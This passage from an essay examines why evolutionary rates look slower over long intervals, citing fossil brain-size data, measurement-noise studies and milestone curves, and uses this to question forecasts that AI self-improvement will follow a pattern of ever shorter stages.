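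Hanson's data on the hunting mode are thin, with only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC. Between them, the population grows from 10,000 to 500,000 over 1.25 million years, which is 5.6 doublings, or one every 220,000 years. These two estimates alone give almost exactly the doubling time in his table, but they can't show whether growth was steady or consisted of fast expansions followed by crashes.

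### Why change looks slower over longer intervals

Measured rates of evolution can understate how fast a species changed, because biologists usually compare two points in time and can't see the reversals in between. Similarly, a woman who paces her kitchen for an hour may walk four kilometres and finish two metres from where she started. Someone who saw only her starting and finishing points would calculate a speed of two metres an hour.

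*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines fourteen studies of 233 fossil skulls from the human lineage. It measures change in standard deviations, each equal to a difference of about 10 percent in brain size. Brains became nearly four times as large over 3.2 million years, or about 128,000 generations. That is a gain of about 13 standard deviations, or an average of about 0.0001 per generation. But when Gingerich compared skulls across many different intervals and extrapolated to a single generation, the median step was 0.15 standard deviations, more than a thousand times the average. If every step had been that large and in the same direction, the whole increase would have taken about 90 generations, or 2,200 years.

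Reversals and standstills can explain the difference. If brains grow slightly in one generation and shrink back in the next, both changes count as steps but add nothing to the long-term total. Gingerich also found little net growth from about 3.2 to 2 million years ago and from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago, with growth concentrated in the periods that followed each. Millien (2007) explains in *Spurious or Island Effect?* that a rate over a long interval averages rapid change with slow change and reversals, so it can't be compared directly with a rate over a short one.

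How much the measured rate falls over longer intervals depends on the kind of change. If a trait moves in one direction at a constant pace, the rate is the same over any interval. If it moves up or down at random, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so the rate over 10,000 generations is a hundredth of the rate over one. If it only fluctuates around a fixed value, the rate over 10,000 generations is a ten-thousandth of the rate over one. In the unaveraged skull data, the rate falls about 700-fold, which is between the falls expected from random change and from fluctuation around a fixed value.

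Measurement error can produce the same effect without any evolution at all. O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, describe an estimated rate as

(true change + error) / time.

An error of half a standard deviation adds 0.05 standard deviations per generation to a rate measured over ten generations, but only 0.000005 to one measured over 100,000. Dividing the same error by a shorter time makes evolution look faster.

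O'Meara and Beaulieu examined five sets of data, including changes in DNA, body size and the number of species. They shuffled the amounts of change at random among the time intervals, which removed any real link between change and time. The shuffled data still showed high rates over short intervals. In the largest set, with 5,886 observations, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9 percent of the variation in rates, compared with an average of 85.6 percent for curves fitted to shuffled data. They conclude that error produces nearly all of the observed pattern.

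Noise may therefore account for part of Gingerich's estimate of 0.15. Nobody has measured the brains of successive generations of early humans, and skulls from a single population differ in size. When Gingerich averaged the skulls within periods of 100,000 years, the estimated step fell from 0.15 to 0.009. Averaging removes both noise and real short-term change, so the lower figure doesn't establish how large the true steps were. The median for living species in field studies is also about 0.15, but errors may have inflated those rates too.

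A rate of evolution over four billion years can't be compared with a rate of AI progress over three months, whether it is reversals, standstills or noise that make change look faster over shorter intervals. The two intervals differ by a factor of about 16 billion. A quantity that changed at random would seem to change about 126,000 times as fast (the square root of 16 billion) over three months as over four billion years, even though the process was the same throughout. The size of this effect for evolution is unknown, since no single trait has a continuous record over such a span.

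A fairer comparison measures both changes over about the same length of time. The colour mutation in Lenski's bacteria took a little under four months to spread from about 1 percent of a population to all of it, not much longer than Meta took to train Llama. These are still different kinds of change, but neither rate includes billions of years of reversals and standstills. AI research also had failed approaches and slow periods over several decades, which measuring one successful training run leaves out.

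The choice of interval also affects the milestone argument. Modis assumed that all milestones are equally important and calculated the change each one brought as

importance / time to the next milestone.

Because he gives every item on the list the same importance, the result must rise whenever the gaps between items get shorter. His curve of accelerating change therefore reflects only the spacing of the list and is not separate evidence that more was changing.

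### Processes that run at the same time

The older processes have continued alongside the faster ones, although the series from billions of years to hours suggests that each process ends when the next begins. Bacteria evolve while people study them, and human brains have become slightly smaller over roughly the last 10,000 years. Children go to school while data centres train neural networks.

Hanson's model allows for this overlap better than Kurzweil's chart. A faster mode can begin as a small part of the economy and grow at its own rate long before it dominates, as farming did for several thousand years while most people still hunted. But evolution, education and network training are more closely connected than separate parts of an economy, because the slower processes produce the learners and programs that the faster ones depend on.

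The series also counts the whole history of evolution but only one lifetime of human learning and one training run, while the hours in the forecast usually refer to one cycle of AI self-improvement. The order changes if every stage is measured by one cycle. Llama's parameters changed every seven seconds during training, but producing a successor with new parameters takes a complete training run, which now lasts months. Self-improvement would then be much slower than training, and adding it as the next stage would break the pattern of ever shorter times.

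AI could still make the cycle of self-improvement much shorter by taking over research from people, making training more efficient, or finding improvements that need no full retraining. Each would remove a particular delay, and developers can measure how much time it saves. They can't infer how long the remaining delays will last from the time evolution took to produce brains, which may partly reflect observer selection.
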